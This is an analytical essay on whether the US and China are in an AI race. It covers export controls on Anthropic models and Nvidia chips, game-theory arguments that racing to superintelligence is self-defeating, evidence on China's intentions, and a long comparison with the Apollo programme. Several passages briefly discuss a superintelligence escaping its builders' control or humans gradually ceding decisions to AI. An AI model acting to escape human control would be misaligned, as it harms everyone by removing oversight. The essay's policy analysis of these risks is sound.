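Winning even 80% of the market does little to decide the race if customers can easily leave. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the US government gave foreign customers a reason to do so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing a cybersecurity risk, used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two of its most advanced models worldwide. One of them, Fable 5, was back within weeks. By then, European politicians were warning about dependence on American technology, and one in France had compared the shutdown to a blockade of the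 Strait of Hormuz.

Smith replied that foreigners had misread the order, which he said was meant to remove everyone's access to the model, including Americans'. That explanation is unlikely to reassure a hospital that lost access overnight. But he accepted that people won't buy American services unless they are confident the supply will continue. So far, though, Nolan reports political alarm, and customers may complain about a supplier for years without replacing it.

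Chips are probably harder to replace than models, because so much software depends on them. Yet Nvidia lost most of its business in China once the US and Chinese governments opposed the trade. According to Axios, Washington restricted its sales and Beijing told Chinese technology companies to stop buying its chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20% to 30%. If those rates continued, an industry a tenth the size of its rival would catch up in about five years. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reports that he said in 2026 that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and had begun exporting its technology.

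Huang uses these facts to argue that Nvidia should be allowed back into China. The same facts also suggest that customers are less tied to a platform than he implies, at least when their government wants them to leave. But it took two governments to push Nvidia out, and an ordinary competitor might not have managed it.

### Would adoption come too late?

Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly could accept all of Ding's historical evidence and still think it irrelevant. If the leader can automate research within a few years, it may have new weapons and factories before its rival has trained enough engineers.

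Sacks answered this in August 2025 by pointing to the close rivalry among American companies, which were specialising in different areas, such as coding and maths. He concluded that no "godlike superintelligence" was pulling far ahead (Fortune, 2025). But one company could still pull ahead later if its progress sped up. Krishnan went further and said that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". That claim now looks premature, given Amodei's reports in 2026 that AI is helping to build its successors.

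A more persuasive reply is that even a brilliant AI changes little until armies, factories and hospitals use it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of Ding's reviewers, wonder whether AI might speed up its own spread by replacing workers. A country without enough engineers might then be able to rent AI systems to do their work. Ding's response to the reviewers doesn't address this possibility. If they are right, wide use would still matter, but America's advantage in training people would be worth much less.

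### Whose interests does the commercial version serve?

The executives who define victory as worldwide use of American technology also sell that technology. The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China* reports that the industry used concern about China to lobby for looser limits on chip exports. Smith asked senators to remove caps on chip shipments to countries including Poland and India while Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries. According to TechCentral, Huang says that America needs to win over China's software developers and that Nvidia therefore needs to be in China.

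Their financial interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make it wrong. Ding doesn't sell chips, and he also thinks that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention. But his theory supports only part of the commercial case. If Brazil's banks, farms and hospitals all ran on American AI, Nvidia and Microsoft would earn more, but most of the productivity gain would be in Brazil. Ding's theory gives the United States a reason to train its own workers and help its own businesses use AI, which Smith also recommends.

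The case for exports has to rest on other benefits. Foreign sales bring American companies money for research, and they give Washington some power over the buyers. The reaction to the June order suggests that using this power could drive away those companies' customers.

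## The view that racing is self-defeating or that the race is largely a story

People who reject the idea of an AI race usually make one of two arguments. Some accept that countries are racing but deny that winning is worth it, because the winner might lose control of what it built or provoke the attack it feared. Others argue that China isn't in the race that Americans describe. Either argument could be right without the other. China might be racing hard towards something that would ruin the winner, or it might have little interest in winning even if winning were safe and enormously valuable.

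People may be building AI as fast as they can although speed doesn't serve even their selfish interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares them to chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

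The Trojan horse analogy is a good reminder that a rival's hurry is no reason to hurry, but it is less helpful for understanding the danger from a rival's AI. The soldiers in the horse would sack only the city that took it in, whereas an uncontrollable AI built in China would threaten Americans too. That gives Americans a reason to stop the Chinese project, but building their own AI would help only if it could fight the Chinese one.

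### Why winning might not be worth it

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat itself, and they use only assumptions that its supporters already make. Their argument goes like this:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
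2. Governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A government that sees a rival about to gain such an advantage therefore has a reason to attack before the rival finishes.
4. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control of it.
5. If the builders did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.
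6. So each country would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

Supporters of racing can't easily reject the first two steps, because their case depends on them. Without a decisive advantage there would be much less to win, and a government that didn't understand superintelligence wouldn't race for it.

The attack in step 3 could fall short of full nuclear war. China might sabotage American data centres with cyberattacks, or bomb a few of them, and gamble that the United States wouldn't respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States might keep its project secret, which would be hard given the electricity, chips and people involved. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, in which case the race would be so close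 that neither side could spare time for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also fear that a race could lead to war, but they give reasons why a government might not attack. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power to stop research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think leaders would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. A race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, since a large share of the world's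 advanced chips comes from there.

The argument about control is harder to answer. If AI improves fast enough to make a small lead decisive, there will be little time to check that each new model does what its owners want. Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it for safety. A leader six months ahead could in principle stop for three months to fix a problem and still come first. But its government, having told everyone that every month counts, would have to choose to give up half its lead.

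Step 5 matters most to people who want America to win for the sake of democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would find it much easier to carry out a coup. Laws that divide up control might prevent this, but a government racing in secret would have little time to write them and little chance to debate them in public.

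Even if all six steps are right, a government might still choose to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build one, because 10% is less than 20%. It would not build one if doing so also carried, say, a 15% chance of starting a war, or if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%.

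So a government's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other side to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the game that represents the case for racing, then change its scores as they add each objection. The table gives one country's score for each outcome.

| Version of the game | Both hold back | Both race | Only this country races | Only the rival races | When holding back is the better choice |
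|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Never |
| After adding the dangers of racing | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Never |
| After adding doubts about dominance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Never (a tie if the rival is certain to hold back) |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | If the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back |

The last column is calculated from the scores. In the bottom row, if p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one-third. The exact fraction isn't meaningful, because the scores only rank the outcomes.

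In the table, only the part of their argument about the benefits of cooperation changes the best choice. The dangers of racing and the doubts about dominance make racing less attractive, but with these scores it is still at least as good as holding back. Game theorists call the bottom row a trust dilemma, because both countries want to hold back and each will do so if it trusts the other enough. Katzke and Futerman reach the same kind of game with different scores.

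Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to doubt that the winner could relax. Even if the winner completely solved alignment (getting an AI to act as its designers intend), criminals or dictators might get hold of the AI, or the loser might start a war. Competition might also push people to gradually hand over decisions to AI systems until humans no longer controlled much. Governments would have to deal with these problems through laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however clever the AI is.

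### A case against the race metaphor itself

Katzke and Futerman's argument can persuade only people who believe that superintelligence would bring dominance. Arbel and Tokson also address people who don't. They argue that the race has no finish line, because a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They think officials should tell the public if that is what they mean by winning. Without such measures, a lead is temporary, since knowledge leaks to competitors and customers can switch to another model.

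Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, much like a lead in any other globally competitive industry. But governments weigh costs against benefits when they regulate medicines, cars and coal-fired power plants, and they see no reason to exempt AI. They complain that race framing makes sensible policies look like surrender. Their examples are common safety standards, slower development of frontier models and agreements on military AI. They propose instead that the United States offer AI that is highly capable and also the safest and most reliable.

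The argument that there is nothing to win is strongest for ordinary commercial and military AI, where it is hard to say what winning would mean. It is less consistent on superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson accept that the strategic advantages could be enormous, which suggests there is something to win. They object that building such a system before anyone can control it would be "collective suicide with extra steps". That may be right, but it is now an argument that winning is too dangerous, and someone who expects control to be easy has little reason to accept it.

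They also expect that companies would balance speed and safety more carefully without a race policy. Companies might do so if they feared lawsuits, but OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing for the same customers.

### Is China running the same race?

People have worried about the language of an AI race for almost as long as they have used it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argued that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He thinks some of these actors gain investment or looser regulation from it. But he also describes a real race to AGI, mainly between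 American companies, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues.

Whether he is right depends largely on what China's government is trying to do. Its AI+ Initiative, which doesn't mention AGI, is modelled on the Internet+ plan of 2015. According to Transformer, the initiative is meant to spread AI through many industries, strengthen the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. The government does mention AGI in its five-year plan of March 2026, but promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. Even this may be a weaker commitment than it sounds in English, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

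The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI using the American approach would require. Some of China's best-known scientists doubt that approach. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that AGI would need a body to act in the physical world and that bigger chatbots wouldn't be enough. They may sincerely believe this, though it is also a convenient belief for a country with plenty of factories and too few advanced chips.

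None of this is conclusive. A plan for using AI in factories and hospitals would not normally include a goal of building superintelligence, and a government with a secret project would leave it out of every published plan. Computing power is better evidence, because large data centres are hard to hide. But the lack of a central project might reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of interest.

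The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by noting that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, about four times what Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. American companies together are still spending far more, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into new data centres.

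The Chinese state also pays for a great deal of AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the country's rise as a broad national effort that includes state-backed industrial policy, and Amadori and colleagues cite an announcement of 1 trillion yuan of investment by the state-owned Bank of China. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's annual AI Index that reported private investment isn't directly comparable with state-backed finance. Comparisons of private investment may therefore understate China's effort. But this spending isn't necessarily aimed at AGI, since a government that wanted only better factories would also subsidise chips and models.

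Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggested in 2025 that if AI development were a real race, governments would pay for frontier models, researchers would stop moving between rival countries, and companies would stop giving their models away. Chinese companies still release open-weight models. It is less clear whether researchers can still travel freely, because China has told its AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite. That suggests Beijing considers their knowledge sensitive, though governments protect commercial secrets too.

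The same kind of test raises doubts about whether Washington believes it is in a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed in such a race would be unlikely to let its rival buy the equipment for it.

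In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". But their evidence dates from 2025 and the spring of 2026, so it doesn't cover Beijing's reaction to the reports that summer of AI helping to build its successors. Chinese officials' complaint about an American monopoly shows that they fear being shut out of AI, but not that they have adopted AGI as a goal.

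The sources on this question also overlap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* and co-wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, while Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. Still, the evidence best fits a government that wants to lead in AI and is keeping AGI open as a possibility, while some companies are more ambitious, and there is no good public evidence of a state-led sprint.

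### How a story could start a race

A false belief can become true if enough people act on it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explains how this could happen with AI. American companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will gain a permanent advantage, partly because rivalry with China is one of the few causes that both parties will fund. But Chinese leaders can hear this too. If they believe it, they will conclude that falling behind would mean permanent subjection to the United States, and American limits on chip sales will start to look like a way of bringing that about. They may then try to catch up as fast as possible or, if they think they can't, try to stop the Americans, for example by disrupting chip production in Taiwan. Either response would seem to prove the American companies right.

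This can happen even if neither government wants a race. Suppose both have the scores in the bottom row of the table, so each will hold back if it thinks the chance of the other holding back is above one-third. At first each puts that chance at 60%, and both hold back. Then American officials announce a race for global dominance, and China's estimate falls to 20%, so it speeds up. The United States notices, lowers its own estimate and speeds up too. Each country now scores 1 instead of 5 and has good evidence that the other is racing, though neither has changed what it wants.

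This is the security dilemma, set off by a mistaken belief that a rival is racing. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning one that becomes true because people act on it. Once the rival really is racing, correcting the original mistake no longer helps.

Something like this may have happened with chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules over the next two years. China then limited exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Werner treats these steps as retaliation, but the fund was the third round of state-led investment in a decade, so China wanted its own chips well before the American controls. Subsidising chip factories is also very different from racing to build superintelligence.

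Race language may also make it harder to argue for caution. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark at a conference is thin evidence, but such language could plausibly cause a Chinese official who proposed slowing down to lose the argument.

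One problem for this theory is that Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, yet the critics say China still isn't racing to AGI. Talk alone therefore seems to be a fairly weak cause of racing. It might have more effect now that AGI looks closer, because Chinese leaders could ignore a race to AGI while it seemed like science fiction.

### What if the other side races anyway?

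China's intentions could change much faster than its capabilities. Several of its companies already want to build AGI, and the government could back them with public money and a shared supply of chips. The plans of 2025 and early 2026 would then be very weak evidence of what China intends. The United States would probably have some warning, since a new data centre takes more than a year to build and is hard to hide, but it would have less if China could take over data centres that its companies had already built.

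This possibility also puts the two arguments against racing in tension. Katzke and Futerman's fear of an attack assumes that Chinese leaders believe in a decisive advantage, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument implies that they mostly don't. A government that thinks of AI as something like electricity has little reason to bomb a rival's data centres. Critics of racing could answer that both cases favour restraint, because either China isn't racing and there is nobody to beat, or it understands the stakes and racing is dangerous. But that answer overlooks the possibility that China is uninterested today and changes its mind while the United States is holding back.

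After prominent scientists called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly objected that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba's roadmap as evidence that China would carry on.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine when a pause would serve a country's own interests. They give a safe victory a value of 1 and assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of experts. If catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good, the expected loss is 1.5, more than victory could be worth. No selfish government would then race against a rival that was holding back. If catastrophe is only twice as bad, the expected loss is 0.3, and victory may be worth the risk.

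In some versions of Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and has more to fear from an accident, while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Opponents of an American pause expect something very close to this. Roussel and colleagues admit that the conditions for a stable pause by both sides currently look limited, though they think rising fear of losing control could widen them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should hold back if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

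Inspections could reduce the need for trust. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about them because they think a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. In 2026 that looks doubtful, since companies sell their most capable models to ordinary businesses and use them to develop the next ones. Inspectors could still count chips and measure electricity use. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so inspections might work only temporarily.

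Another proposal, made by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in 2025, is that each great power should deter its rivals from building superintelligence by being ready to sabotage any attempt, first with cyberattacks and with missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow everyone down for a while. They can't tell whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would, because a government might fire on a data centre by mistake.

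Finally, American companies are racing against one another whatever China intends. Showing that China has no plan to build AGI wouldn't stop OpenAI from racing Google. But it would change who could slow the race. If most of the companies in it are American, the US government could apply the same limits to each of those companies without changing which was ahead. Chinese developers would gain some ground, but perhaps less than people fear, because they would have fewer new American models to copy.

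## The space race and AI compared

The White House cites the space race as its model for AI. That race began with Americans guessing at a rival's intentions, much as critics say the AI race has. In the early 1960s, the United States spent about three years racing to the Moon before the Soviet Union decided to go there. Historians have since read files from both governments, so they can say what each side wanted, what the race cost and what the winner gained.

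### How Washington chose the Moon

The Soviet Union won the early contests in space. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 and sent the first person into orbit, Yuri Gagarin, on April 12, 1961. Eight days later, in his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), President Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether there was any space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". His suggestions included a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, and a crewed flight to the Moon and back. According to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA’s Priorities*, Kennedy told a press conference the next day that he was already leaning towards the Moon.

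Hugh Dryden, the deputy head of NASA, wrote in his *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator* that there was "no chance" of beating the Soviets to a space laboratory for several people. In a letter of April 29, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun explained why a Moon landing was different. He wrote that a Soviet rocket could put 14,000 pounds into orbit, while the American one-man capsule weighed 3,900 pounds, so the Soviets could launch a small laboratory that year. But landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as theirs. Neither country was likely to have such a rocket, so both would have to build one, and the Soviet lead in existing rockets would matter much less.

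Von Braun gave the United States a "sporting chance" of sending a crew around the Moon first and an "excellent chance" of making the first landing, in 1967 or 1968. Johnson's reply to Kennedy, *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), identified a landing in 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project the United States could win. According to American Spacecraft's *An Assessment of the Decision*, the United States chose a landing because it was so far beyond either country's abilities that the early Soviet lead "would not predetermine the outcome". On May 25, Kennedy asked Congress to fund it. Many people had thought a landing too expensive before Gagarin's flight, according to DPLA's *International Politics*.

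The finish line was thus a political choice by the United States, which was behind. If the goal had been to put the first person in orbit, the race would already have been over. Dryden also pointed out that the United States led in communications and weather satellites. He thought communications satellites would clearly benefit people throughout the world, but Kennedy had asked for something dramatic, and they were "not as dramatic as manned flight".

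Arbel and Tokson contrast AI with the space race, which they say "had a clear flag-on-the-Moon moment". The Moon was the finish line only because Kennedy chose it. A government could choose a finish line for AI too, and David Sacks's benchmark of 80% market share looks rather like one, since it measures success in a business where American companies were already strong. The Moon was a better choice in one respect, because it was clear who had got there.

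### A rival that started late

Soviet leaders did not respond to Kennedy's announcement at first. The historian Asif Siddiqi explains in *A secret uncovered* (2004) that they were enjoying their lead and didn't recognise how serious the Americans were. By July 1963, news of NASA's progress had begun to change this. Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet spacecraft designer, put the Moon at the top of his list of uses for the N-1, a giant rocket he had originally meant for purposes ranging from military satellites to flights to Mars.

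The Soviet government still hesitated because it had more pressing social and economic needs and wanted to match the United States in strategic weapons. The missile forces, which controlled the money for space, saw little or no military use in a Moon landing and lobbied for more missiles, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

In a talk reported by Seattle Astronomy (2015), the space historian John Logsdon said of September 1963 that "the United States was racing only itself." That October, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said publicly, "At the present time, we do not plan flights of cosmonauts to the moon" (quoted in Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev no plans to put Soviet astronaut on moon*). Kennedy answered that the United States would try to reach the Moon before 1970 regardless. In November, The Harvard Crimson's *Moon Shot* (1963) remarked that his administration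 seemed anxious to keep using the word "race" whatever the Russians intended.

Khrushchev then changed his mind. In January 1964, NASA launched its first rocket that could lift more than any Soviet one, and in May it launched another carrying a test version of the Apollo capsule. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* recounts that one of Korolev's engineers told Siddiqi the May launch might have led Korolev to make a Moon landing his top priority. On July 17, Korolev met Khrushchev in the Kremlin, told him that a landing would cost about $4 billion, and won his approval.

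A secret decree of August 3, 1964 committed the Soviet Union to landing cosmonauts on the Moon in 1967 or 1968. Korolev had three or four years to do it, while Kennedy had given NASA more than eight. The N-1 rocket didn't fly until 1969. All four launches failed, and the government cancelled the project in 1974. Siddiqi attributes the early delays to too little money, trouble with the engines and a lack of facilities for testing them on the ground.

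This history supports both sides of the argument about China. Critics of the AI race can say that Americans spent three years racing without an opponent, and that their own programme then led the Soviets to compete. Korolev used the threat of Apollo to win over Khrushchev, much as American AI companies now cite China in Washington. But people who distrust Chinese statements can point out that Khrushchev's denial was out of date within ten months, and that the decree stayed secret for almost forty years. Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, wrote in early 1964 that he didn't think the Soviets were making a substantial effort to land a man on the Moon, which was correct then but no longer true by the autumn.

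### What Apollo cost, and whether Americans wanted it

The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. NASA took about 4.4% of the federal budget that year, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11* (2019). A project that took the same share of the American economy in 2019 as Apollo did would have cost about $702 billion.

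Aiming for an earlier Moon landing seems to have made the space programme more expensive. In 1961, Dryden estimated that the existing programme, with a landing between 1970 and 1975, would cost $22.3 billion over the ten years to 1970. With a landing in about 1967, the ten-year cost rose to $33.7 billion, about 50% more. He attributed the increase largely to paying for the programme in a shorter time. Some of the increase may therefore be spending that the slower programme would have needed after 1970 anyway, so his figures may overstate the cost of speed.

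Through most of the 1960s, the majority of Americans didn't think going to the Moon was worth the money. The historian Roger Launius collected the polls of the period in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003). When pollsters asked whether the government should pay to send astronauts to the Moon, more than half said yes only once, in October 1965. A majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the first landing, and that majority was just 53%. Throughout the decade, between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. In 1964, only 26% agreed that the country should "go all out to beat the Russians" to the Moon, according to Gallup (1999).

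Launius warns that poll results depended heavily on the question. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget, 16% wanted to raise it, and about half wanted neither. Someone could think Apollo was a poor use of money and still not mind much that it continued.

Launius concludes that Kennedy's government went to the Moon for Cold War reasons and that the public acquiesced. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, lists the Moon programme among the national security decisions that public opinion shaped. Both views can be right if alarm over Gagarin's flight mattered in 1961 and then faded. Launius does describe the crisis behind the original decision as fleeting. In that case, the race brought Apollo a burst of support, and the programme then had to continue for eight years with much less.

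### Kennedy's offer to go together

Kennedy twice proposed turning the race into a joint expedition. In June 1961, less than two weeks after asking Congress for the money, he asked Khrushchev in Vienna, "Why don't we do it together?" Khrushchev was interested at first but reportedly refused the next day, saying disarmament had to come first, according to NASA's *President Kennedy and Soviet Premier Nikita Khrushchev*.

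Kennedy repeated the offer publicly at the United Nations on September 20, 1963. Logsdon sees it as part of a policy of easing tensions after the Cuban Missile Crisis, following that August's treaty banning most nuclear tests. Kennedy's speechwriter, Arthur Schlesinger, had forgotten about the Vienna conversation. He was looking for something dramatic to offer Moscow, thought "what the hell", and wrote a joint Moon mission into an early draft of the speech.

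Nobody had warned Congress. Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, told his staff that he would "just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas". The subcommittee that controlled NASA's funding came within one vote of cutting Kennedy's $5.7 billion budget request to $4.2 billion. NASA eventually received $5.2 billion, but Congress barred it from spending any of it on a joint mission, as The Hill notes.

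Publicly, the Soviet government showed little interest. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father had been generally receptive. Logsdon says advisers talked Khrushchev out of the idea because working together would reveal that the Soviet Union had no rocket capable of the trip. After Kennedy's assassination in November, the Soviets stopped considering it seriously. Khrushchev had no personal relationship with Johnson, and the missile forces were firmly opposed.

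Frye noted at the time that Kennedy's offer to go to the Moon with the Soviets may have weakened his case for the space budget. Congress had agreed to fund the program to beat the Soviets, and some members saw less reason to fund a joint trip. An American president who promised dominance in AI and then proposed to build it jointly with China could expect a similar reaction.

A joint mission also had practical problems that an agreement on AI might avoid. Frye thought truly combining American and Soviet equipment would cost more and delay the landing until well into the 1970s. Most proposals for cooperation on AI ask rivals to accept common limits while each builds its own systems, so they are more like the nuclear test ban treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed weeks before the speech.

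### The deaths of 1967

On January 27, 1967, a fire broke out in an Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad and killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. The cabin was full of pure oxygen. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove, and pressure from the fire held it shut. Rescuers removed the hatch nearly five minutes after the crew reported the fire.

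*Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the report of the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, mostly blamed the fire on complacency. NASA had used pure oxygen safely for years, and the committee could find no other explanation for why hundreds of highly trained people, including the astronauts, had failed to see that the test was dangerous. The report also criticised careless work. After the fire, investigators found a wrench socket left in the capsule.

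The committee did not list schedule pressure among the conditions that led to the accident. The nearest thing to it was a set of last-minute changes to the test procedures, which staff had agreed to verbally but not written down. NASA's review board found that these changes had not contributed to the fire. The committee's findings don't establish that haste caused carelessness in this case, although a hurried organisation may well be careless.

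In March 1967, Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training cosmonauts, told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo 1 astronauts and that the Soviets were in no such hurry. Less than two months later, Vladimir Komarov died when his Soyuz 1 capsule crashed.

The evidence of haste is much stronger here. The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, Siddiqi's account of the Soyuz 1 flight, describes three earlier uncrewed Soyuz tests. One spacecraft was lost during re-entry, the next launch ended in an explosion that destroyed the pad, and the third capsule was found at the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the designers still recommended sending a cosmonaut instead of running another uncrewed test, over the objections of a department head, Ivan Prudnikov, who thought the new heat shield needed more testing. According to the article, engineers reported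 in mid-April at least 101 faults in Soyuz 1 and the second spacecraft due to meet it in orbit.

The official commission found that the main parachute had stuck in its container after a sudden change in pressure deformed the container. Siddiqi traces the accident back to political pressure to fly in time for the anniversaries of 1967, a management culture that discouraged dissent, and the wish to catch up with the Americans, who had made ten successful Gemini flights in the two years since a cosmonaut last flew.

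Vasilii Mishin, who ran the Soyuz project, later recalled senior officials shouting "Let's go, let's go!" at exhausted engineers. But he denied that deadlines had caused any mistakes, saying that nobody would have approved a system without being certain that it worked. He had recommended the flight himself, which gave him a strong reason to believe this.

NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire shows that a country in a race can stop to fix things. NASA restricted the flammable material in the cabin, designed a hatch that opened quickly, and set up a flight safety office independent of the people running the programme. It still reached the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline. It had time for the delay partly because the Soviet rocket wasn't ready. An AI company whose nearest competitor is a few weeks behind might find it harder to stop.

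### What the winner got

The United States won great prestige from the space race. Launius quotes a 1971 episode of the television comedy *All in the Family* in which the working-class character Archie Bunker says that his copy of the Apollo 14 insignia sets his country apart from "all them other losers". The Moon landing was close to winner-take-all, because the second country to put a man on the Moon would have gained much less attention. The Soviet Union gave up before landing anyone there.

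But the American victory in the race to the Moon did little to keep the Soviets out of space. They launched Salyut, the first space station, in 1971, and later built a larger one called Mir. Their probes landed on Venus and Mars. The victory also did not give the United States a monopoly on satellites. The decree that ordered a Soviet Moon landing also ordered work on communications and weather satellites, and that work went ahead without the landing.

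Even the American lead on the Moon was temporary. The United States stopped going after six landings. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA said that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required". Max Scott observes in *Beyond the Space Race* that American officials now talk of returning before China gets there. They would not need to race there again if winning in 1969 had settled who would dominate the Moon.

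### How AI differs

Scott, a former diplomat who later worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, argues that the comparison fails mainly because of AI's pace and scope. The space race had milestones that gave the public a sense of completion, whereas AI improves continuously and affects every part of the economy. The table lists these differences and several others.

| | Race to the Moon | AI development |
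|---|---|---|
| Finish line | A landing and safe return, chosen by Kennedy | None that the rivals agree on |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Mostly investors and customers in the United States; companies and the state in China |
| Who builds | One government programme on the American side, with private contractors | Many competing companies |
| Visibility of progress | Launches were hard to hide, but Soviet plans were secret | Anyone can test released models, but companies keep unreleased ones private |
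| Use of the product | A few flights, with no customers | Everyday use by businesses, governments and the public |
| Ease of copying | Low, because each country had to build and test its own rocket | High for many methods, lower for chips and data centres |
| Harm to third parties | Small, since the crews took most of the risk | Potentially large, since accidents and misuse can affect people anywhere |

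Copying affects who benefits from being first. Frye pointed out that the Soviets could learn much about American space technology by reading advertisements and technical reports in the professional press. That wasn't enough to make their N-1 moon rocket work, because the hard part was building and testing the engines. In AI, knowing that something works can help a follower much more. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it kept its methods quiet, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

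Advanced chips are more like rockets in this respect, because a company can know exactly what a chip does and still lack the factory to make it. So the space race may be a fair analogy for some AI hardware, even though it is a poor one for the models.

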